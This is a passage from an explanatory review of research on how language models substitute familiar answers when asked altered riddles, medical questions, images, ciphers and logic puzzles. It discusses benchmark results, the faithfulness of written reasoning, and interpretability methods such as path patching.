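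The researchers emphasize that the model still fell back on familiar reasoning, but their figures also suggest that doubts about the question caused much of the *extra* harm from extended reasoning in this model. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 34 altered AIME problems and the margins are around 8 points. A hint may also help just by making the model read more carefully, as Mukhopadhyay and colleagues intended their prompt to do.

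### Do the written steps show what produced the answer?

The evidence that models notice a change and then override it comes largely from their written reasoning, which may not show what produced the answer. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models and checked whether the answer changed. On school mathematics problems, removing a sentence changed GPT-5.4's answer 8.8% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6's 4.8% of the time. It changed o4-mini's answer 87.5% of the time, and the answers of two smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 over 91% of the time.

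If the figure is low, a remark such as "this must be a typo" could be a justification for an answer the model would have given anyway. Researchers could test this by removing the remark and checking whether the model still gives the default answer. A low figure doesn't prove that the model ignored its own steps, since another sentence may contain the same information.

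## Does the same failure appear with medical questions and images?

The same kind of mistake could matter far more in medicine than in a riddle about a cowboy. In a well-known ethics case, religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child's life, and doctors must decide whether to overrule them. In 2025 Shelly Soffer and colleagues changed the case so that the parents had already consented. According to Mount Sinai, the New York hospital group that took part in the study, many models still recommended overruling the refusal.

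The researchers also altered a riddle from the 1970s. In the original, a boy and his father are in a car accident, and the surgeon refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's son. The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother, which many people don't consider. The altered version states that the surgeon is the boy's father, but some models still answered that the surgeon must be his mother.

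Both replies make sense only as answers to the original problems, and neither edit makes the problem harder. A reader might suspect a mistake in the altered riddle, since the text already contains the answer, but there is nothing odd about parents agreeing to a transfusion. Examples like these show that substitution can happen in medical ethics, but not how often.

### Exam questions without the right option

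Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard medical test set, and replaced the correct option (in one question, "Reassurance") with "None of the other answers". They used only the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that the new option was correct.

All six models did worse. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4% and Llama 3.3 from 80.9% to 42.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each lost between 26 and 37 percentage points.

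The edit changes the task, though Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons should score the same on both versions because the clinical reasoning hasn't changed. With the original options, a model can pick the best one even if it is unsure about all of them. In the altered version, it has to reject every specific treatment or diagnosis on the list, including a second-best one that may look acceptable. The clinician didn't confirm the new option for 32 of the 100 questions, presumably because another answer was still defensible in many of them. The study had no human participants, so it didn't measure how much harder the edit makes the questions for doctors.

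The edit also removes the default answer from the list, so the errors can't show substitution. Asking the same questions without options would be more informative. If a model suggests reassurance without seeing any options but picks a wrong option from the list, it has the medical knowledge and fails on the format.

### Questions that invite a medical habit

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents 100 new questions in which a usual medical response is wrong, an approach based on Luchins's work on habit. One describes a patient who has no brain but takes blood thinners and has symptoms that suggest bleeding in the brain. In another, about measuring blood pressure on an amputated limb, o1 followed the usual advice to measure again and recommended a special forehead cuff, which does not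 exist.

The four best models scored between 48% and 52%, and five physicians averaged 66%. These questions have no ordinary versions, so we can't compare a model's scores on the two. Some of the questions describe very strange patients, and 53 include seeking more information as an option. A model that rarely chooses this option could lose marks without having recalled a familiar case.

The physicians' errors help indicate whether the questions are simply difficult. Physicians averaged 36% on the 20 questions that most of them got wrong and 73% on the rest. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 51% on those 20, which implies about 52% on the other 80. Its accuracy was therefore almost the same on the questions that were hard for physicians as on the others. That suggests that the model and the physicians had difficulty for different reasons, but it doesn't show that the model's errors came from habit. Kim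 and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet established that their questions measure this.

### Patients whose diagnosis changes

A larger test from 2026 does have matched originals. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, built 5,383 pairs of patient descriptions covering 49 diseases. The second description in each pair keeps most of the first but replaces the symptoms that distinguish the correct diagnosis from its closest rival, so that the rival becomes correct. The last two columns of this table cover only pairs in which the model got the original right:

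| Model | Original right (%) | Old diagnosis for altered patient (%) | Altered patient right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3 | 51.9 | 29.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6 | 60.9 | 20.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1 | 43.0 | 29.4 |

When GPT-5 misdiagnoses these altered patients, it gives the old diagnosis about 73% of the time. A high share is unsurprising, even with 49 diseases to choose from, because the researchers selected patients for whom the original diagnosis and its rival were almost equally likely, which gave a model good reason to consider both. But a model that couldn't decide between them would name each about equally often, and GPT-5 named the old one nearly twice as often as the new one.

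Flawed items could explain some of this, because language models rewrote the descriptions and may have left in signs of the old disease. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and accepted 96.1%. They judged the intended diagnoses instead of making their own, so there is no human score to compare with the models' accuracy, which was low even on the original descriptions.

Chen and colleagues also sorted GPT-5's errors by how the reply handled the changed symptoms. Over 35% of these replies ignored the symptoms completely, 43% mentioned them but analysed them too little, and 22% mentioned them but explained them away. GPT-5 therefore seems to have missed some changes and discounted others. Across all the models, such errors were especially common for pulmonary embolism and early HIV infection, which can resemble common conditions such as flu or anxiety.

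### Animals with an extra leg

Pictures raise a different problem because a model can give the usual answer by failing to see the change. Vo and colleagues tested models on altered pictures, including a five-legged puma and an Adidas logo with four stripes. Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about 66 unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered pictures, their accuracy was 2.12% for counting animals' legs, 17.57% for shoe logos and 0.44% for car logos.

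Difficulty making out small details may explain part of the result for car logos, which often take up only a small area of the photograph. For the animals, the researchers checked this more directly by training a simple classifier on the output of a vision encoder, the component that turns a picture into numbers for the language model to work with. The classifier got the leg count right 95.26% of the time, so the encoder's output did contain information about the extra leg. However, this check requires access to a model's internals, so it presumably used open models instead of the five commercial ones.

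The researchers also removed the backgrounds from every kind of picture. Average accuracy rose from 17% to 38%, and the share of default answers fell from 76% to 35%, so the backgrounds had been prompting the familiar answer. But other wrong answers rose from about 7% to 27%, as models that stopped giving the usual number still often miscounted. Both expectation and weak counting seem to have contributed to the errors.

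### Lines that really do differ in length

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) drew a version in which one line really is much longer and altered nine other illusions similarly. People have no trouble with these pictures. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini recognized the real illusions but also described most of the altered pictures as illusions. Fascendini and colleagues later modelled their riddle pairs on this design.

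When the prompt began with "In the following visual illusion", the three models treated all or nearly all of the altered pictures as illusions. This is weaker evidence because the prompt was misleading. Ullman also made simplified pictures to check that the models could judge properties such as length and brightness. The three leading models said that some of these pictures were illusions too. The other five models got many of the simplified pictures wrong, so their mistakes on the altered illusions may just reflect poor visual perception.

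Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, added a better control. For each of 27 illusions, they made a matching pair of pictures without the pattern that causes the illusion. They also asked each question in two opposite forms, such as whether two circles are the same size and whether they are different, and gave credit only if both answers were right. These were some of the scores, in per cent:

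| Model | Illusion, original | Illusion, altered | No illusion pattern, original | No illusion pattern, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92 | 4 | 97 | 52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76 | 21 | 92 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 68 | 28 | 89 | 49 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46 | 51 | 84 | 62 |

The illusion pattern lowered GPT-5's accuracy by only 5 points when the famous answer was right but by 48 points when it was wrong, as one would expect if the model recognized the illusion and gave the remembered answer. For Claude Opus 4.1, accuracy fell by about 21 points in both cases. The researchers interpret this as competition between memory and perception, but a pattern that simply makes the picture harder to judge would have the same effect. GPT-5 also got only about half of the altered pictures right without the pattern, so poor visual perception was also a problem.

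When the researchers told the models to ignore prior knowledge and compare the sizes in the illusions carefully, GPT-5's accuracy rose by 64 points on the altered pictures but fell by 84 on the originals. They conclude that GPT-5 could detect the difference once it stopped relying on memory. However, a model that switched from nearly always answering "same" to nearly always answering "different" would show the same changes in accuracy without comparing the sizes any better.

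### Have the gaps narrowed?

The newest models in these tests still do much worse on altered pictures than on normal ones. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) has 554 pairs of pictures, each with one normal picture and one altered to show an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. Sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on the normal pictures, at 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right.

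People scored 98.9% and 97.5%. The answer for each picture was the majority vote of 25 people, so individual mistakes are not counted, but the scores still show that the altered pictures are clear.

The default answer made up 77% of the models' errors, compared with the third expected if errors were spread randomly over the three wrong options. Without the default answers, accuracy on the altered pictures would be about 81%, so substitution explains most but not all of the drop.

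Accuracy on altered pictures also fell as the number of parts rose, from 69% with two parts to 20% with seven or more. Accuracy on normal pictures showed no such decline. More parts are harder to count, but a familiar number, such as a spider's eight legs, is no harder to remember than a smaller one. This suggests that the models often weren't counting the parts in normal pictures either.

The 42-point drop is about half the one Vo and colleagues found in 2025, but the two tests are too different to show that models have improved. For example, accuracy on altered flags was about 9% in the earlier test and 78% in the newer one, but the earlier test included stars and stripes, which can be numerous, while Alzahrani and colleagues deliberately kept most counts small. Vo and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and Grok-4 on their own pictures and found similarly poor results.

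Alzahrani and colleagues mostly tested models with extended reasoning off. Turning it on for four open-weight models raised their accuracy on altered pictures by only 3.8 points on average. Warning all sixteen models that some images were digitally altered raised accuracy by 4.3 points.

In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested models on everyday pictures and brain scans. For the scans, they pasted a tumour from one type of MRI scan into another type and asked whether it matched its surroundings. This tests whether a model notices an inconsistency, not whether it can diagnose a tumour. Across the whole test, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on the original images to 46.7% on the altered ones, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 70.7% to 46.6%. The prompts drew attention to the usual fact before asking the question, so some of the answers that matched that fact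 may have come from the prompt rather than from memory. Cropped or enlarged views of the relevant area helped these two models but did little for several open models, and sometimes made their results worse.

It is harder to tell whether the gaps have narrowed in medicine. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok-4 all scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on unaltered questions from the Japanese medical licensing exam, according to *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*. The older models that Bedi and colleagues tested also did well on ordinary questions, so high scores don't show how the newer models would do on altered ones. In the test by Chen and colleagues, models that were more accurate on the original questions were not generally less likely to repeat the old diagnosis.

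### Where the default answer comes from

These tests extend the evidence far beyond famous puzzles, but with less control over what was in the models' training data. Fascendini and colleagues could estimate a model's familiarity with a riddle by having it continue the text. For pictures, the closest equivalent is to check that the model can state the usual count, as Vo and colleagues did. We can safely assume that most dogs in the training data have four legs, but nobody knows how many pictures of five-legged dogs it includes.

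The patient descriptions are different again because there is no famous text to recall. The researchers wrote them from structured medical data, and the old diagnosis is the default only in that it fits the original patient. A model that repeats it is probably relying on typical links between symptoms and diseases. This is broader than recalling the solution to a riddle, and it is useful for most patients.

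One test by Vo and colleagues shows that the misleading expectation can come from the image itself rather than from training. For the test, they invented grids in which the number of shapes in each cell followed a pattern, then changed one cell. The grids were new, so the models can't have remembered the answers. But the models counted the shapes in the changed cell correctly only 22% of the time, and in 56% of their errors they gave the number that would have fitted the pattern.

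## Can recall and computation be told apart by other means?

A model that gives 42 as the sum of 27 and 15 may have remembered the answer or computed it, and the answer doesn't show which. Wrong answers can leave the same uncertainty. A model that gives 89 for 27 + 62 in base nine has substituted the decimal question for the one posed, but it may have remembered the decimal sum or added the columns correctly in base ten.

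To learn more about whether a model recalled or computed an answer, researchers need evidence besides the answer itself. They can get some by having the model continue a riddle from its opening words, or by comparing its reasoning with the solution to the familiar version. Researchers have also counted how often tasks appear in web text, trained models on puzzles they designed, interfered with a model's internal signals, and replaced the facts in a document while keeping its structure.

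### Common and rare ciphers

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 3, "cat" becomes "fdw", and counting back three places recovers it. Online forums use a shift of 13, known as rot-13, to hide spoilers. Explanations of ciphers often use a shift of 1, or a shift of 3 because Julius Caesar used it.

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) estimated how often each of the 25 possible shifts appears in a large collection of web text, and found that these three were the most common. They then asked GPT-4 to decode 100 sentences at each shift, telling it the shift and showing it an example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and about half with a shift of 13. It decoded less than 3% with any other shift, including 2% with a shift of 2.

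Difficulty can't explain why a model would decode text with shifts of 1 and 3 but not 2. GPT-4 is also unlikely to have memorized the encoded sentences, which the researchers made from news articles. It probably learned the letter pairs for particular shifts, such as "f" for "s" in rot-13. If so, it was recalling part of a method and applying it to new text.

The researchers found similar differences in other tasks. These are some of GPT-4's scores, in per cent:

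| Common task | Rarer task | Common | Rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo a shift of 13 | Undo a shift of 2 | 51 | 2 |
| Join the first letters of some words | Join the second letters | 76 | 3 |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 33 | 0 |
| Sort words alphabetically | Sort words in reverse order | 80 | 32 |
| Sort numbers, largest first | Sort numbers, smallest first | 80 | 82 |

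The common formula in the third row converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. The last row is a control for the one above it. Alphabetical order appears in the web text about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but the two ways of sorting numbers appear about equally often. GPT-4 sorted numbers equally well in both directions, so reversing an order doesn't seem to be hard in itself.

Frequency is only a rough guide, though. GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with a shift of 13, which was by far the most common in the sample. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's training text may have had a different mix of documents. A more basic limit is that practice also improves real skills. A person who has sorted thousands of lists alphabetically may be slow at sorting in reverse order without having memorized any list. The effect of frequency therefore shows that GPT-4's skill was narrow,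 but not that it had stored the answers.

GPT-4 also seems to have made some errors by filling in what it couldn't decode with likely text. With a shift of 12, it decoded a sentence about something not exactly planned from the beginning as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." This is fluent English but not the default answer to anything, so a count of default answers would miss it. GPT-4's accuracy with rot-13 fell from 51% to 13% when the correct output was an improbable string of words.

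### Counting and memory in one task

GPT-4 wasn't asked to work step by step in those tests. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, had it decode seven-letter words one letter at a time. It averaged 32% accuracy across all the shifts, whereas without the steps it had scored zero on most of them.

The number of places to count for a shift of $n$ is

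$$\min(n,\ 26 - n)$$

because a solver can undo a shift of 25 by moving one place forward instead of 25 back. If GPT-4 was counting and sometimes slipped, its accuracy should have fallen as the shift approached 13 and then risen again. It did fall between 1 and 12 and recover at the largest shifts, but it also jumped at 13, which takes the most counting. The general shape is what one would expect from error-prone computation, and the jump is what one would expect from memory of rot-13. Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 showed similar patterns.

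GPT-4's written steps suggest that it sometimes decoded rot-13 text directly, without relying on those steps. The researchers counted how often it wrote down at least one wrong letter but still ended with the right word. For common words, this happened in 55 of 100 cases with rot-13 and 34 of 100 with a shift of 4. A model could do this by noticing that its letters almost spell a real word. But that can't explain the right answers for nonsense such as "xcbrouw", where the counts were 19 with rot-13 and 1 with a shift of 4.

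When the researchers replaced the letters with numbers, GPT-4 was nearly perfect, so it could do the arithmetic the cipher requires. Similarly, GPT-4 with code could solve the scrambled-alphabet puzzles.

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that an early version of OpenAI's o1 closed most of the gap between common and rare tasks. It formed acronyms correctly from the first letters of words 100% of the time and from the second letters 99.9%. However, it used far more reasoning tokens for the second letters, so token counts can show that a rare task takes a model more work even when its accuracy is near 100% on both tasks.

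The difference in accuracy also came back when the tasks were harder. The model was better at sorting words into alphabetical than reverse alphabetical order when they all began with "i", and better at decoding a shift of 13 than a shift of 12 when the decoded sentence was unlikely. These results are from 2024, and newer models may show the effect only on even harder tasks.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

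If memory competes with instructions, a larger model might do worse because it has memorized more. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Participants submitted sets of questions and showed how GPT-3 models of different sizes did on them. One of the contest's tasks, Memo Trap, asks the model to complete a well-known phrase with something other than its usual ending. Another, Resisting Correction, asks it to repeat an ungrammatical sentence without fixing it.

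*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that on six of the contest's eleven tasks, accuracy fell as models grew but rose again in the largest ones. With one worked example in the prompt, accuracy no longer declined steadily on any task. In 2025 Gema and colleagues gave the contest's tasks to reasoning models and varied the amount of reasoning rather than model size. More reasoning mostly helped or made no difference, and it helped every model on Resisting Correction.

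Larger models know more famous phrases, but they are also better at following instructions. Which effect is stronger can change with size, so a falling score isn't a reliable measure of memory, and scores can rise even if the model still remembers the phrases.

### Training a model on known puzzles

With commercial models, researchers have to estimate what was in the training text. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* avoids this problem by training models on puzzles that the researchers generated themselves. In these puzzles, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Ann says, "Ben is a knave," and Ben says, "We are both knights." Ben can't be a knight, because then Ann would be one too and her statement would be false. So Ben is a knave and Ann is a knight. If Ben instead says, "One of us is a knave," then Ben is the knight and Ann is the knave.

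The researchers measured memorization by changing one statement, or part of one, in each puzzle and checking whether the model could still solve it. Their score is

$$\text{LiMem} = \text{Acc} \times (1 - \text{CR}) = \frac{\text{solved} - \text{solved before and after the change}}{\text{all puzzles}}$$

where Acc is accuracy on the original puzzles and CR is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after the change. If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles but only 40 of those after the change, its score is 0.5. A low score means little on its own, since a model that solves nothing scores zero.

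Random errors also raise the score. A model with a random 70% chance of solving any puzzle would score 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 without having memorized anything. Comparing scores on puzzles from the training set with scores on new ones therefore gives better evidence. After training, the models generally had higher scores on the training puzzles, reaching about 0.5 on those with eight people.

Yet the same models also got better at new puzzles. Training on puzzles with one number of people generally improved accuracy on puzzles with other numbers. GPT-4o-mini, trained on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no reasoning steps, solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, up from almost none. Random guessing would get all eight roles right about once in 256 tries. There are around 10<sup>24</sup> possible puzzles of this size, so the model's training data can't have included more than a tiny fraction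 of them.

During training, Llama 3 8B's memorization score rose even though the model failed the changed versions of a smaller share of the puzzles it had solved. This can happen because the score multiplies that share by the model's accuracy. If accuracy rises from 40% to 95% and the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score rises from 0.32 to 0.57. A memorization score can therefore rise even as the model gets better at handling variants.

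When the prompt defined knights as liars, accuracy fell almost to zero. The researchers suggest that the models kept treating knights as honest. If so, the models had learned to solve the puzzles but still substituted the familiar version for the one posed.

They also looked for signs of reasoning inside Llama. A simple classifier using the model's internal signals separated true statements about a puzzle from false ones almost perfectly. The researchers scored the classifier on the same statements they had fitted it to, which makes high accuracy easier to reach. But accuracy was much lower with signals from the model before training, so the training seems to have changed what the model represented.

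This is the most direct support for Wu and colleagues' view that reasoning and reciting can coexist. It comes from two fairly small models and one type of puzzle, but the researchers knew exactly which puzzles they had trained the models on. Finding that a model has memorized a problem helps explain where that one answer may have come from, but it is poor evidence that the model can't solve similar problems.

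### How a model adds the extra one

If a prompt contains 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, continuing the pattern gives 7 for 3 + 3, while ordinary arithmetic gives 6. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, tested six openly available models on such sums. All of them picked up the pattern to some extent, and the newer ones were nearly perfect after eight examples. The researchers then traced how Google's Gemma 2 9B did it.

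They focused on attention heads, the parts of a language model that bring information from earlier in the text to the current position. Their method, *path patching*, compares two runs of the model. In the normal run, the examples are ordinary sums and the model prefers 6. In the altered run, the answer in each example is one too high and the model prefers 7. The researchers copy a head's output from the normal run into the altered run, letting the change reach only a chosen later part of the model. If the preference moves back towards 6, that head helped to add the one.

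To measure the effect, they use $F$, the model's internal score for 6 minus its score for 7:

$$r = \frac{F_{\text{patched}} - F_{\text{altered}}}{F_{\text{altered}} - F_{\text{normal}}}$$

If $F$ is 4 in the normal run, −4 in the altered run and −2 after the patch, $r$ is 2/(−8), or −25%. The patch has moved the model a quarter of the way back to ordinary addition. A value of −100% would mean a full return. Of the heads the researchers single out, the most influential had an effect of −27%.

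They found three groups of heads and propose that these work together as follows:

- At the answer to each example, one group looks back at the equals sign and registers that the answer differs from the expected one.
- At the final equals sign, a second group looks back at the example answers and carries over the instruction to add one.
- In the last two layers, a third group combines this with the rest of the calculation.

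The strongest test replaced the output of six heads in the second group with their output from the normal run. The model's accuracy on the altered sums fell from 86% to zero, and it gave the ordinary sum every time. Doing the same to six randomly chosen heads had little effect. The model had evidently been adding normally and then applying a separate correction, since removing the correction left the addition intact.

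The researchers also added the output of these heads to a prompt with no sums in it, such as "2=2" followed by "3=". If the heads carry an instruction to add one, the model should become more likely to answer 4. Each head did only part of this. For example, one raised the score of the next number, while another lowered the score of the original number. With three weaker heads included, their combined effect was to add one.

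Ye and colleagues report that the models reuse the same mechanism in several other tasks, including ciphers, multiple-choice questions with shifted answers, and addition in base 8. The sum of 7 and 5 is 12 in base ten and 14 in base 8, so a model could make this kind of correction by adding normally and then adding two. It would then be solving the variant with the default skill, as it would by converting a base-nine sum to decimal and back. But reusing some heads doesn't show that the model handles every part of a base-8 sum this way.

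This kind of experiment can show what produces an answer, which neither scores nor written reasoning can do reliably. But it requires access to a model's internals, and here it explains a success on one-digit sums. Nobody has yet traced a failure on a famous puzzle in the same detail in these models, and such a puzzle involves far more text and many more steps.

### Real and invented facts

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, tested memory of facts rather than of puzzles. They took 100 Wikipedia passages on well-known topics, such as the Apollo program, and wrote 12 questions about each. They made ten invented versions of every passage by replacing the people, places, dates and numbers. Rules kept the text coherent, so casualty figures still added up to the total and events stayed in order.

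For many questions, changing the facts changes the answer but not the method. If a real programme ran from 1961 to 1972 and the invented one runs from 1958 to 1971, the correct duration changes from 11 years to 13. A model that answers 11 for the invented programme has probably recalled the real one.

All nine models did worse on the invented passages. On reasoning questions whose answers had changed, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 points (7.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.6), but only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers matched the real fact. Familiar facts helped the models, but the models rarely gave them as answers when they no longer applied.

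The drop may occur because invented names are harder to keep track of. The questions whose answers stayed the same partly test this, because they use the same invented passages. Accuracy on them fell reliably for only three of the nine models, so unfamiliar text doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Models may also use what they know to confirm or correct answers about real topics, which would raise their scores on the real passages without producing default answers on the invented ones.

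Another reason for the low rate is that a fully invented passage contains few reminders of the original, whereas an altered riddle keeps nearly all the famous wording. When the researchers replaced only some of the facts, accuracy fell until about half were invented, then partly recovered as they replaced the rest. This suggests that memory interferes most when the text is still recognizable. The 1.0% to 3.2% comes from the wholly invented passages, so it doesn't conflict with the much higher shares of default answers on famous puzzles.

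### Puzzles with clues removed

In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) took 48 logic grid puzzles from a public test set and removed clues until each had two, three or four solutions. The puzzles are the same type as the Einstein puzzle but smaller. The published solution still satisfies the remaining clues, so a model that remembers it can give it and still be correct. If memory guides the answer, the model should give the published solution more often than it otherwise would.

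At first sight, the results suggest that the models recalled their answers. Three main models attempted each puzzle 32 times. On puzzles with four solutions, a model's most common solution made up 65% to 78% of its valid answers, compared with about 35% expected from random choice. Different models also had the same most common solution on about 70% of the puzzles.

But the models also favoured particular solutions on newly made puzzles, which had no published solution to remember. Hou and Tang could often predict these favoured solutions by assuming that a model fills in the item with the fewest possible values first, tries values in the order listed in the prompt, and stops at the first complete solution. On the published puzzles, reversing the order of the values raised the share of answers that matched the newly predicted solution by 33 to 41 percentage points, whereas a stored solution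 wouldn't depend on that order.

To test for memory directly, the researchers shuffled the clues and values and compared how often each model gave the published solution with a forecast based on search order:

| Model | Difference from forecast (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +0.51 | −4.59 to 5.72 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | −0.05 | −6.33 to 6.18 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.60 | −4.58 to 5.65 |

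None of the models showed a detectable preference for the published solution, and such a preference didn't explain the agreement between models either. When two models shared a favourite, that favourite was the published solution in 32.8% of cases, compared with the 42.3% expected if the models had chosen independently and at random.

This limits the memory explanation because a repeated answer, even one that several models share, can come from a common way of working through a problem. Search order doesn't explain everything, since after the shuffling the models still favoured one solution by 11 to 13 points more than forecast. But preferences for the published solution and for alphabetical order together accounted for less than 4% of the remaining gap between the forecast and observed variety of answers.

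The result doesn't rule out a small effect, as the intervals include preferences of 5 or 6 points. More importantly, nobody knows whether these models saw the puzzles in training. If they didn't, they had no solutions to remember, and the test doesn't show what they would do with one. Even if they did, the puzzles are much less widely copied than the Einstein puzzle, for which Beyer and Reed found signs of recall, and shuffling the clues may have made them harder to recognize. Researchers could settle the question by training a model on half of the puzzles with their solutions, then testing it on all of them with clues removed. If the model preferred the published solutions only in the half it was trained on, that preference would have to come from memory.
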